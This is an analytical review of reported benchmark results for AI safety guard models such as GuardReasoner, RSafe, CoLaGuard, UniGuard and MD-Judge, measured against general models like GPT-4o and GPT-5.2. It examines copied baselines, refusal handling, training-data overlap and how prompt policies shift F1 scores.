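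## Later guard models tested by their developers against GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude

The guards of 2023 and 2024 output a verdict immediately. In 2025 several research groups began to build reasoning guards, which write a short analysis of the text first. This copies chain-of-thought prompting, where a user asks a general model to work step by step. The developers report that their reasoning guards beat GPT-4o by several points or more, but GPT-4o's scores vary so much between papers that the size of any one lead is poor evidence of how much better the guard is.

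### GuardReasoner

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) took the training data of WildGuard, AEGIS, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, gave GPT-4o each prompt and response with the correct labels, and asked it to write out the steps leading to those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 steps. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write such steps, followed by verdicts on prompt harm, refusal and response harm. Because GPT-4o was given the labels, the guard models learned to imitate its style of argument but to predict the datasets' labels. They can therefore score higher than GPT-4o on these datasets without being more accurate on other data.

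In a second stage, the guard answered each training example several times. If some answers were right and others wrong, the researchers trained it to prefer the right answers to the wrong ones, giving more weight to the examples it failed most often. This raised the 8B model's average F1 only from 83.3 to 84.0.

It is hard to tell how much the written reasoning helps. An 8B control model trained on the same four datasets, with labels but no reasoning, averaged 67.5, compared with 83.3 for the reasoning version. But the control's training seems to have gone wrong, since a model trained only on WildGuard's labels averaged 78.9. On harmful responses, the one task where the control beat the WildGuard-only model, adding reasoning raised F1 by just 0.3 points.

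Liu and colleagues tested on the 13 benchmarks Rao and colleagues had used, of which six cover prompts, five cover responses and two cover refusals. The last column below averages the three tasks. All scores here use the original labels. Liu and colleagues also report higher scores after correcting some labels.

| F1 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardTest, prompts | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest, responses | Three tasks |
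|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 62.3 | 80.9 | 78.6 | 65.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 73.4 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 69.8 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 79.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 83.8 | 10.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.8 | 63.4 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.1 | 79.7 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 63.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 6.9 | 13.9 | 9.4 | 31.0 | 20.1 | 29.7 |
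| ShieldGemma 9B | 67.9 | 78.6 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 47.0 | 58.9 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 72.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 82.0 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 72.4 | 70.1 | 87.4 | 85.8 | 74.8 | 81.8 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 84.1 |

GuardReasoner reports that its 8B model beats GPT-4o with chain of thought by 5.74 points on average, but the two averages, 84.09 and 78.62, differ by 5.47, so two digits were probably swapped. The 8B model leads Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general model in the table, by 4.2 points. Its reported 20.84-point lead over Llama Guard 3 includes refusal detection, which Llama Guard 3 wasn't built for. On harm detection alone, the lead is 14.4 points.

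Much of GuardReasoner's lead over GPT-4o comes from benchmarks with matching training data. It was trained on the training splits that go with ToxicChat, BeaverTails, AegisSafetyTest and WildGuardTest. On prompts, it leads GPT-4o with chain of thought by 3.1 points in an average weighted by benchmark size. ToxicChat and WildGuardTest contribute 3.8 points to that lead, and the other four sets together reduce it by 0.7. GuardReasoner loses most on OpenAI Moderation, the largest prompt set with no matching training data, where even GPT-4 without chain of thought is 9.4 points ahead of it. Matching training data doesn't fully explain the 6.8-point lead on responses, since only about half of it comes from BeaverTails and WildGuardTest, and GuardReasoner is also 19.5 points ahead on HarmBench.

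### Which scores were new

Liu and colleagues appear to have copied some baseline scores from the WildGuard paper, although they write that they replicated the results using the baselines' original code. Their harm-detection scores for WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 are identical to that paper's, with one decimal place and an added zero, while other rows have two full decimals. They also list WildGuard's refusal score on XSTest-Resp as 94.7, which is its published score for detecting harmful responses. The correct figure is 92.8. Six other rows in the refusal results repeat their response-harm scores in the same way.

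The scores for the general models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma appear to be new. GPT-4's scores differ widely from those reported by Rao and colleagues, at 81.4 against 70.5 on OpenAI Moderation and 65.5 against 77.3 on WildGuardTest responses. WildGuard's scores vary much less. *RealGuard* (2026) reports slightly different figures for it on all five response sets, apparently from a new run, but each is within 0.4 points of the original. It is therefore fairly safe to copy a guard's score from another paper if the test items are the same, but a general model's score is only meaningful together with its prompt.

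Scores from a new run can also be wrong. ShieldGemma 2B scored 6.9 on ToxicChat here and 70.4 in Google's own test, while the 9B model scored 67.9 and 69.4. Google used the best possible threshold, but that can't fully explain the 2B model's gap, since the 9B model's score barely changed. The 2B model's low score is more likely due to a set-up mistake than to poor detection.

### When the judge refuses to judge

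General models sometimes decline to assess a harmful text. Liu and colleagues report average rejection rates of 24.75% for GPT-4, 36.81% for GPT-4o, 39.84% for o1-preview, 42.53% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 45.92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted each rejected item as harmful or, when the task was to detect refusals, as a refusal. They don't break the rates down by benchmark or label, so readers can't recalculate the scores with rejected items excluded.

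The effect on F1 depends on which items the judge rejects. A rejected harmful item becomes a true positive, and a rejected benign item becomes a false positive. Take the version of ToxicChat used here, with 362 harmful and 2,491 benign messages, and an invented judge with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

- With no rejections, F1 is 74.6.
- If it rejects a tenth of the harmful messages at random, F1 rises to 75.8.
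- If it rejects a tenth of the benign messages at random, F1 falls to 57.2.

GPT-4o's F1 of 64.5 means it had at most 399 false positives of any kind, equal to 16% of the benign messages. If it had rejected 36.81% of the benign messages, those rejections alone would have produced 917 false positives, and its F1 couldn't have exceeded 44. GPT-4o must therefore have rejected mostly harmful items, or rejected more items on other benchmarks than on ToxicChat.

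Rejections may have hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet more, and neither of its WildGuardTest scores is a sound measure of its judgement. It scored 63.2 on the prompts, where a detector that flagged every prompt would score 63.1. Its score of 10.7 on the responses implies that at most a third of the harmful ones counted as flagged. One possible reason is that the researchers recorded rejected items as "prompt harmful, response refused", which would leave the response marked as harmless.

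GPT-4's score depends on the prompt it is given as well as on rejections. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so a rejection can only raise its score. Yet GPT-4's F1 of 78.7 means it caught about 65% of them, while in Rao and colleagues' test it caught them all.

An operator might reasonably block any text that the judge won't assess, and Liu and colleagues' scoring fits that policy. An operator who instead sent those texts to a second model or a person would get different results, which can't be predicted from these data.

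### RSafe and a very weak GPT-4o

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, trained a guard model to reason without using reasoning traces from a teacher model. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote several analyses of each text and was rewarded for following the format and reaching the right verdict. They used only about 10,000 examples, some from the training splits of ToxicChat and BeaverTails.

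RSafe scored an F1 of 72.8 on ToxicChat, 76.4 on OpenAI Moderation and 83.2 on BeaverTails, compared with 22.6, 49.3 and 45.9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ToxicChat score means it caught only about a fifth of the harmful messages. Zheng and colleagues used ToxicChat's full test half, which is harder for every detector, but WildGuard's score fell only from 70.8 to 63.1.

The prompts are a better explanation. RSafe's prompt listed eighteen categories of harm and told the model to reason first. The prompt published for GPT-4o listed only the eight category names from OpenAI's moderation policy and didn't ask for reasoning. With RSafe's prompt, the same Qwen model scored 66.8 on ToxicChat and 75.8 on OpenAI Moderation before reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model without that training is unlikely to be three times as good as GPT-4o at this task. The shorter list can't be the only problem,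 because GPT-4o did badly even on OpenAI's own dataset.

RSafe's result on WildGuardTest is more informative about the guard, since RSafe's developers kept that data out of training. Its F1 was 77.2, the same as Llama Guard's in their test. When they put WildGuardTest's own categories in the prompt, RSafe's F1 rose to 82.3. That is well below GuardReasoner's 89.2, but GuardReasoner's training included WildGuard's data.

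### Reasoning without writing it out

Writing an analysis makes GuardReasoner slower. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) measured 4,408 milliseconds per query for GuardReasoner 8B and 111 for Llama Guard 3. Liu and colleagues had reported 36 milliseconds for GuardReasoner, probably because their software processed many queries at once.

Sai and colleagues' guard, CoLaGuard, reasons in hidden states, the internal numbers from which a language model computes its next word. A reasoning guard normally writes its reasoning one word at a time, with each word fed back in as input. CoLaGuard instead feeds its hidden state back in six times, blended with a weighted average of the likely next words, and then gives its verdicts. The researchers first trained it to write out GuardReasoner's reasoning traces, then replaced the written steps with hidden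 ones, one at a time, until no written steps were left.

The 8B version took 342 milliseconds per query and was about as accurate as GuardReasoner. With every benchmark weighted equally, it averaged 84.2 on prompts and 83.3 on responses, against GuardReasoner's 84.4 and 83.1. GPT-4o with chain of thought averaged 80.6 and 74.3, but those averages use scores from the GuardReasoner paper and therefore its treatment of rejected items.

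GuardReasoner's table of prompt results is missing a value in the Llama Guard 3 row, which shifts the later numbers in that row one column to the left. Sai and colleagues copied the row as printed, so they give Llama Guard 3 a score of 99.5 on AegisSafetyTest instead of 71.4, and 68.5 on WildGuardTest instead of 76.2. With the correct numbers, CoLaGuard leads Llama Guard 3 by about 10.3 points, not the 8.24 they report.

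Most of that lead doesn't depend on the hidden steps. CoLaGuard averaged 83.8 over both tasks with all six steps and 80.9 when the researchers skipped them, still about 7 points above Llama Guard 3. The training data probably matters more than the extra computation, although a guard trained from the start without hidden steps would be a fairer comparison.

Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) saves time by giving a risk category as its first token and adding an explanation only if the operator wants one. The 8B version scored 86.6 on WildGuardTest's prompts and 83.7 on BeaverTails. Its developers compared these results only with those of other guards, not with a closed frontier model.

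### UniGuard against GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

A guard with 0.6 billion parameters came close to two much newer general models, but on different kinds of test. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several forms, such as a long conversation or a log of an AI agent using tools. They then trained a small existing guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on these to give the same verdict whatever the form. ATBench tests whether a detector can spot unsafe behaviour in agents' logs. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench test whether it can apply a policy supplied with each item.

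| F1 | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG-4B (built for agents' logs) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B (built for policies) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Pham and colleagues call UniGuard "competitive" with the larger models. That is fair for Claude, which UniGuard beats on two of the three tests, and for GPT-5.2 on ATBench and DynaBench, but GPT-5.2 is 17 points ahead on PolicyGuardBench. The specialised guards beat GPT-5.2 on the tests they were built for and do worse on the others, where PolicyGuard-4B does very badly.

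On the older benchmarks, Pham and colleagues compared UniGuard only with the guard they had started from, not with GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to check that the new training hadn't worsened UniGuard's performance. It scored 74.6 on ToxicChat, 78.1 on OpenAI Moderation, 85.6 on WildGuardTest's prompts and 85.3 on BeaverTails, each within a point of the original guard's score.

### Newer general models on the older benchmarks

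Two papers by guard developers from June 2026 test newer general models on BeaverTails and WildGuardTest, though the results here cover only responses. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence as the chatbot writes it, and also tests the guard on complete answers. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard for text and images.

| Complete responses (F1) | Tested in | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | XSTest |
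|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yu and colleagues | 81.8 | 74.4 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yu and colleagues | 70.2 | 59.4 | 89.3 |
| WildGuard | Yu and colleagues | 83.8 | 75.3 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Yu and colleagues | 84.3 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yu and colleagues | 67.7 | 70.7 | 90.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yu and colleagues | 69.8 | 66.7 | 89.0 |
| SentGuard | Yu and colleagues | 81.2 | 80.0 | 91.2 |
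| GPT-5.1 | *SingGuard* | 80.4 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *SingGuard* | 79.6 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | *SingGuard* | 82.2 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | *SingGuard* | 67.8 | 70.3 | 90.4 |

WildGuard, a guard from 2024, still scores slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on BeaverTails and WildGuardTest. GPT-5.5 also scores lower on all three sets than GPT-4 did in Rao and colleagues' test two years earlier, when GPT-4 scored at least 83.0 on BeaverTails, 77.3 on WildGuardTest and 91.3 on XSTest. General models have improved greatly since then, so weaker understanding is unlikely to explain the lower scores. More probably, the scores depend on whether a model separates safe from unsafe content the way the annotators did, and a more capable model doesn't automatically do that.

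Llama Guard 3 has almost the same scores in both papers, so they probably used the same test items. GPT-5.1's score of 66.7 on XSTest therefore looks like the result of a prompting or set-up problem, especially since Qwen3-VL-235B, a general model with public weights, scored 91.0 in the same test.

Many developers still compare their guards with much older models. *ConsisGuard* (May 2026) compares its guard with GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and o1-preview, all released in 2024 or earlier. The newest general models in any of these developers' comparisons are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

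## Experiments that vary what the guard was trained on

Guards tend to win their developers' tests on benchmarks that resemble their training data. The results tables alone don't prove that the resemblance is the cause, because the guards also differ in base model, size and prompt. Several experiments changed the training data while keeping most other things fixed, and the effect was large. Leaving out one small source of training data can make a guard that outscored GPT-4 score below it.

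### Leaving out parts of WildGuard's training data

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard four times, each time leaving out one of its four sources of training data, and tested every version on the same prompts. GPT-4's scores are in the last row for comparison.

| Source left out (F1 on prompts) | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | AegisSafetyTest | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, plain | WildGuardTest, adversarial |
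|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 98.9 | 91.7 | 85.5 |
| Real conversations (1,888 items) | 60.5 | 69.8 | 90.2 | 100 | 92.2 | 84.6 |
| Human-written prompts (9,491) | 71.5 | 71.1 | 79.4 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Synthetic adversarial (about 41,000) | 71.1 | 75.3 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 77.1 |
| Synthetic plain (about 34,000) | 75.3 | 73.5 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 93.4 | 85.7 |
| *GPT-4* | 68.3 | 70.5 | 84.4 | 100 | 93.4 | 81.6 |

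The smallest source in WildGuard's training data has the largest effect on its ToxicChat score. This source is 2% of the data and consists of prompts that real people typed to chatbots. Without it, WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points, from 2.5 points above GPT-4 to 7.8 below. No other score in that row moved by more than 2.3 points. Removing 2% of the data is too small a change to explain the drop by volume, so the likely cause is less familiarity with what real users write. WildGuard can't have learned ToxicChat's labelling rules well from these prompts, because their labels came from OpenAI's moderation API, which scores only 25.4 on ToxicChat.

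Removing the human-written prompts from the training data lowered WildGuard's score most on AegisSafetyTest, where it fell from 5 points above GPT-4 to 5 points below. About a third of the removed prompts were the NVIDIA prompts that GPT-4 had relabelled, so here too the training labels weren't the benchmark's own.

Leaving the synthetic adversarial prompts out of WildGuard's training data lowered F1 by 8.4 points on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts and by only 1.0 on its plain ones, and raised it by 3.2 on OpenAI Moderation. These prompts are nearly half of the training data, so leaving them out also makes the training set much smaller. If size were the main cause, scores should have fallen on all three, so the loss came mostly from the missing adversarial examples.

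The HarmBench results are harder to explain. Rao and colleagues list no adversarial prompts in their version of the benchmark, yet the F1 score fell from 98.9 to 86.7 without the adversarial training data, and to 79.3 without the plain data. These scores correspond to a recall of 98%, 77% and 66%. A lack of copyright examples might be the reason, since HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text and the plain data holds 1,507 of WildGuard's 1,771 synthetic training examples on that subject. The guard would then have a gap in the policy it learned, rather than trouble with the style of the prompts. This explains the drop without the plain data better than the drop without the adversarial data.

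The results for responses are less clear-cut. Removing the human-written prompts lowered F1 from 84.4 to 79.6 on BeaverTails and from 64.2 to 56.8 on SafeRLHF, even though this source contains no responses. Both benchmarks take questions from Anthropic data that also supplied many of the removed prompts, which might explain their drops, but the largest drop was on XSTest-Resp (94.7 to 81.8), whose questions come from elsewhere. Rao and colleagues report one score per version, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but these drops are much larger.

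The same paper allows a broader comparison, in which the whole training set changes but the base model doesn't. Llama Guard and one of Rao and colleagues' test models both start from Llama 2 7B. The test model, trained on WildGuard's data, scored 89.5 on WildGuardTest's prompts, against 56.0 for Llama Guard, and 73.8 against 61.6 on ToxicChat. The ranking reversed on OpenAI Moderation, where the test model scored 72.8, 3 points below Llama Guard. The same pattern holds for Llama Guard 2 and a model trained on WildGuard's data, which both start from Llama 3 8B. The prompts and policies also differ, so the data doesn't account for all of the difference.

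### Three guards on and off their own datasets

BeaverDam, ToxicChat-T5 and MD-Judge were each trained on data from a benchmark that later tests used. BeaverDam is a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that Ji and colleagues trained on BeaverTails. Rao and colleagues tested BeaverDam and MD-Judge on responses. MD-Judge is a Mistral 7B model with broader training data.

| Responses (F1) | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmBench | XSTest-Resp | WildGuardTest |
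|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | 72.1 | 58.4 | 83.6 | 63.4 |
| MD-Judge | 86.7 | 64.7 | 81.6 | 90.4 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4 | 86.1 (or 83.0) | 67.9 | 86.1 | 91.3 | 77.3 |

BeaverDam beat GPT-4 on BeaverTails and on SafeRLHF, which shares its questions with BeaverTails, but lost on the other three test sets. On WildGuardTest it trailed by 13.9 points, and by 22.4 points on responses to adversarial prompts.

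ToxicChat-T5 is a more extreme case, with only 0.74 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on ToxicChat alone. Bassani and Sanchez compared it with MD-Judge and with Mistral 7B, a general model that they prompted to moderate without training it for the task. An asterisk marks a guard trained on the dataset's training split.

| GuardBench (×100) | ToxicChat, F1 | BeaverTails, F1 | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | HarmBench, recall |
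|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat-T5 (0.74B) | 82.2* | 44.8 | 69.5 | 30.0 |
| MD-Judge (7B) | 81.6* | 88.7* | 77.4 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 41.5 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 51.6 |

On ToxicChat, the smallest model in this table scored twice as high as the prompted Mistral, but on HarmBench it caught 30% of the harmful requests, while Mistral caught 52%. It failed on BeaverTails partly because the task didn't match its training, which used only prompts. Mistral's score of 69.6 on BeaverTails is also unimpressive, because more than half of the items are unsafe and a detector that flagged every item would score about 71.

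ToxicChat's labels follow a definition of offensive language, which may explain why ToxicChat-T5 misses requests for help with crimes. On HateCheck, a set of short hateful and harmless statements, ToxicChat-T5 had an F1 of 56.2 and Mistral 87.9. The definition can't explain ToxicChat-T5's low score there, because hate speech is offensive under any such definition. The more likely reason is that the statements don't look like messages to a chatbot.

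MD-Judge shows that a guard can do well on its own datasets without failing on others. It had trained on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and a million conversations from LMSYS. On WildGuardTest's responses it was half a point behind GPT-4 and ahead of WildGuard itself. The effect of training is easier to judge for MD-Judge than for the other two guards, because Bassani and Sanchez also tested Mistral with MD-Judge's policy. With base model and policy roughly matched, most of the gain from training was on the two benchmarks included in it. MD-Judge leads Mistral by about 15 points on both ToxicChat and BeaverTails and by 5 on HarmBench, but trails it by half a point on OpenAI Moderation.

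The language of the prompts also affects which model scores higher. On English prompts, MD-Judge scored 86.1 and Mistral (with its standard policy) scored 80.4. On machine translations of those prompts into German and French, MD-Judge scored slightly lower than Mistral.

### One method, three training sets

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) provides the cleanest test. Its guard, ARBITER, writes a short argument that a prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two, then gives a label and the phrases that justify it. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, generated its own arguments for the training data, so they did not carry over a larger model's judgment. The researchers trained one version on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. AEGIS 2.0 is the successor to NVIDIA's first safety dataset,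 and WildGuardMix combines WildGuard's training and test data. The scores are averages over three training runs, with in-distribution results in bold.

| ARBITER (F1 on prompts) | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on AEGIS 2.0 | **87.2** | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| Trained on WildGuardMix | 81.9 | **89.1** | 68.0 |
| Trained on ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | **82.3** |

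On every test set, the version trained on matching data scored highest, leading the other two by 4.9 to 15.7 points. The standard deviation between training runs was at most about 1 point. The versions averaged 86.2 on their own datasets and 76.4 on the others. ToxicChat's training set, with about 5,000 messages, is far smaller than WildGuardMix, which may have hurt the ToxicChat version on the other tests. But size doesn't explain why that version did best on ToxicChat, since it had the smallest training set.

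The pattern doesn't depend on ARBITER's way of reasoning. When Islam and colleagues trained the same base model to give labels and phrases without arguments, the matching version again scored highest in every column. It also did so with Qwen3-8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B as base models. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) repeats the design with a faster guard and gets almost the same averages, 86.9 and 76.3. Each version of the faster guard learned from the ARBITER model trained on the same dataset, so this isn't independent confirmation.

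Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, concluded instead that reasoning makes a guard less sensitive to the kind of prompts it trained on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning, using 5,000 examples from either WildGuardMix or AEGIS 2.0, and the two versions averaged 84.2 and 84.1 across a range of benchmarks. But these averages hide opposite differences on individual benchmarks. Islam and colleagues list separate scores for two of these reasoning models. The AEGIS version leads by 1.9 points on AEGIS 2.0, and the WildGuardMix version leads by 4.8 on WildGuardMix. The corresponding leads for Islam and colleagues' models without reasoning were nearly the same, at 2.3 and 5.1 points.

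Islam and colleagues didn't test a zero-shot frontier model, so their study can't show which kind of detector is better on unfamiliar prompts. It does help in interpreting the developers' tests, where WildGuard's biggest lead over GPT-4 on any prompt benchmark was 5 points. Training a guard on data that matches the test prompts raises its score by about that much or more.

### Why familiar data helps

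Training data that matches the test set could help a guard in at least three ways. The guard could learn the style and subjects of the texts, learn what that dataset's labellers count as harmful, or see near-copies of the test items. ARBITER's design changes all three at once. Other experiments partly separate the first two.

**Labelling rules.** NVIDIA trained two copies of Llama Guard on the same prompts but with different rules for the ambiguous ones, which annotators had marked "Needs Caution". The Defensive version treats these prompts as harmful, and the Permissive version treats them as benign. In Rao and colleagues' tests, the two versions had equal average F1 scores on the public prompt sets, but the Permissive version was 7.2 points ahead on OpenAI Moderation and the Defensive version was 11.6 points ahead on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts. The labelling of borderline cases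 can therefore change F1 by as much as a change of dataset does.

ARBITER's error rates also point to labelling rules in one case. On AEGIS 2.0, the version trained on WildGuardMix missed fewer harmful prompts than the version trained on AEGIS 2.0 (7.8% against 14.0%), but it wrongly flagged more of the benign ones (38.5% against 13.5%). It could evidently detect harm in these prompts, and a higher threshold might have fixed much of the problem. In four of the six out-of-distribution tests, however, ARBITER made more errors of both kinds than the version trained on the test's own dataset. Moving the threshold couldn't have closed the gap in those four tests, because it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

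Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a similar mixture with a much simpler detector. It scores a text from a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing it. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Averaged over eleven datasets, it was 0.849 when the detector was calibrated on the same dataset and 0.728 when it was calibrated on the other ten. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so some of the loss is in the ranking itself. The threshold transferred even worse, with one carried over from other datasets raising the false-positive rate to between 77% and 94%.

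**Style and subject.** WildGuard's results on ToxicChat and AegisSafetyTest are the best evidence here. The prompts removed from training resembled the test prompts but had labels from a different source, so the gain from including them must come mainly from their text. Cruder evidence comes from a detector that only counts words, ignoring their order. It matched Sadhu and colleagues' average of 0.728 on unfamiliar datasets, so such detectors evidently rely a good deal on vocabulary.

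Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested directly whether classifiers pick up on dataset style, using 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. Simple classifiers that read Llama 3.1 8B's activations reached an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each test dataset entirely. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets are all malicious or all benign, so knowing the source is nearly enough to label a prompt in this collection. But AUROC barely changed when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, and Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap between the two AUROC scores. Recognising the source helps less on benchmarks like ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which mix harmful and harmless items, though a guard could still learn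 how often items from each source are harmful.

Fomin searched for duplicates across datasets and found them only among benign prompts. This doesn't rule out inflated in-distribution scores for guards, which would come from copies shared between the training and test parts of one dataset. ToxicChat could contain such copies because Lin and colleagues split its messages at random, so if several users pasted in the same jailbreak text, it could have landed in both parts. WildGuard's real conversations may also overlap with ToxicChat through their common link to LMSYS. None of these experiments deleted near-copies of the test items from the training data, retrained the guard and tested it again, which would show whether the copies inflated its score.

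## GuardBench: forty datasets and a general model given two policies

The experiments on training data changed the guard but not the model it was compared with. For one comparison in GuardBench, Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, kept the guard fixed and ran a general model on the whole benchmark twice, with a different policy each time. With the second policy, the general model almost matched a guard built on the same base model on English prompts, despite having no training for the task.

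GuardBench didn't test any frontier models, so it provides no direct evidence about them. The largest model it tested has 8 billion parameters, a limit the researchers attribute to their hardware, and they left out closed moderation services such as OpenAI's. The only general model is Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, an open model about the size of the guards. GuardBench can still show how much a zero-shot judge's score depends on the policy it is given.

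### What the benchmark contains

Of the forty datasets, 28 contain English prompts and seven contain conversations in which the detector judges the last message. Bassani and Sanchez built the other five. The existing datasets had to be public, in English and under a permissive licence, with labels that fit widely recognised kinds of harm. The researchers kept the harmful requests from jailbreak collections but removed the jailbreak text around them. GuardBench therefore doesn't test the disguised requests on which WildGuard outperformed GPT-4 in WildGuardTest.

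UnsafeQA is the researchers' own set of 22,180 answers. They had an uncensored model answer harmful questions from the other datasets, sometimes with instructions to answer safely and sometimes not. The instruction determined each answer's label, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. This seems inconsistent with their rule against labels from automated tools, though they report that the model was surprisingly good at producing the answers they wanted.

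All 19 datasets with no safe items are English prompt sets, so only nine of the 28 English prompt sets can reveal false alarms. Bassani and Sanchez warn against treating a good score on the 19 as proof of quality. They also note that the safe-or-unsafe labels hide differences between types of harm, and that the benchmark may lack content that is harmful only in a particular setting, such as finance.

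Results on some of the mixed datasets are also hard to interpret. Half of the conversations in DICES 350 are unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67. The best model in the paper scored 34.2. On I-Physical-Safety, which is also half unsafe, the best score was 65.5, again no better than flagging everything.

The paper's 13 models include Mistral twice, once for each policy, along with six guards and five older classifiers trained on social-media text. The older classifiers did very badly on plain requests for help with something harmful. Detoxify's three versions caught at most 2% of the instructions in AdvBench, probably because such requests can contain no offensive words. MD-Judge and NVIDIA's Defensive version of Llama Guard did best on prompts, and MD-Judge did best on conversations. Mistral already beat the original Llama Guard on 22 of the forty datasets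 with the first policy.

### Swapping the policy

MD-Judge, a further-trained Mistral 7B, scored higher than plain Mistral on 35 of the forty datasets. To find out whether the training or the policy was responsible, Bassani and Sanchez ran Mistral first with the moderation prompt its makers recommend and then, without changing its weights, with MD-Judge's policy. The two policies cover much the same harms but differ in wording and structure.

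| F1 (×100) | Mistral, makers' prompt | Mistral, MD-Judge's policy | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 41.5 | 67.1 | 81.6* |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.0 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| XSTest | 82.6 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| ToxiGen (subtle hate speech) | 64.8 | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| BeaverTails | 69.6 | 74.0 | 88.7* |
| HarmfulQA, conversations | 64.8 | 42.7 | 67.6 |
| English prompts, merged | 80.4 | 85.6 | 86.1 |

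The asterisks mark datasets whose training splits MD-Judge had trained on. The last row merges most of the English prompt sets into one.

With MD-Judge's policy, Mistral improved on 36 datasets and got worse on four. It beat MD-Judge on 20 of the forty, tied on one and lost on 19. On the merged English prompts, the new policy narrowed the gap between Mistral and MD-Judge from 5.7 points to 0.5. ToxicChat supplies about a sixth of those prompts, so MD-Judge's prior exposure to that dataset may account for some of the remaining gap.

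MD-Judge kept a large lead on the two datasets it had been trained on. The new policy cut that lead by less than a quarter on BeaverTails, to 14.7 points, and by about two thirds on ToxicChat, to 14.5 points.

Giving Mistral a policy also raised its F1 on all nine English prompt sets that contain safe items, by a median of 7.3 points. This suggests that it became a better detector, whereas simply flagging more texts would have been enough to raise its recall on the 19 all-unsafe datasets. The gain on ToxicChat is especially hard to get by flagging indiscriminately, because only 7% of its messages are unsafe. The paper doesn't report precision and recall separately, so the gain there could come from fewer false alarms, fewer misses or both.

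The new policy helped much less on conversations. Across the eight conversation sets, including UnsafeQA, F1 rose by an average of 1.2 points, because a 22-point fall on HarmfulQA cancelled most of the gains. Mistral's recall also fell from 81.0 to 57.4 on a set of questions that people had used with the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak. Perhaps the prompt from Mistral's makers covers subjects in those questions that MD-Judge's policy omits.

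Bassani and Sanchez conclude that existing safety training data may add little to a general model with a well-written prompt. That conclusion is reasonable for English prompts outside MD-Judge's training sets, but too strong for BeaverTails. Inan and colleagues include a comparison with GPT-4 in the appendix of the first Llama Guard paper, so Bassani and Sanchez's complaint that the paper has no comparison with a general model isn't quite right.

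### What this means for a baseline with one prompt

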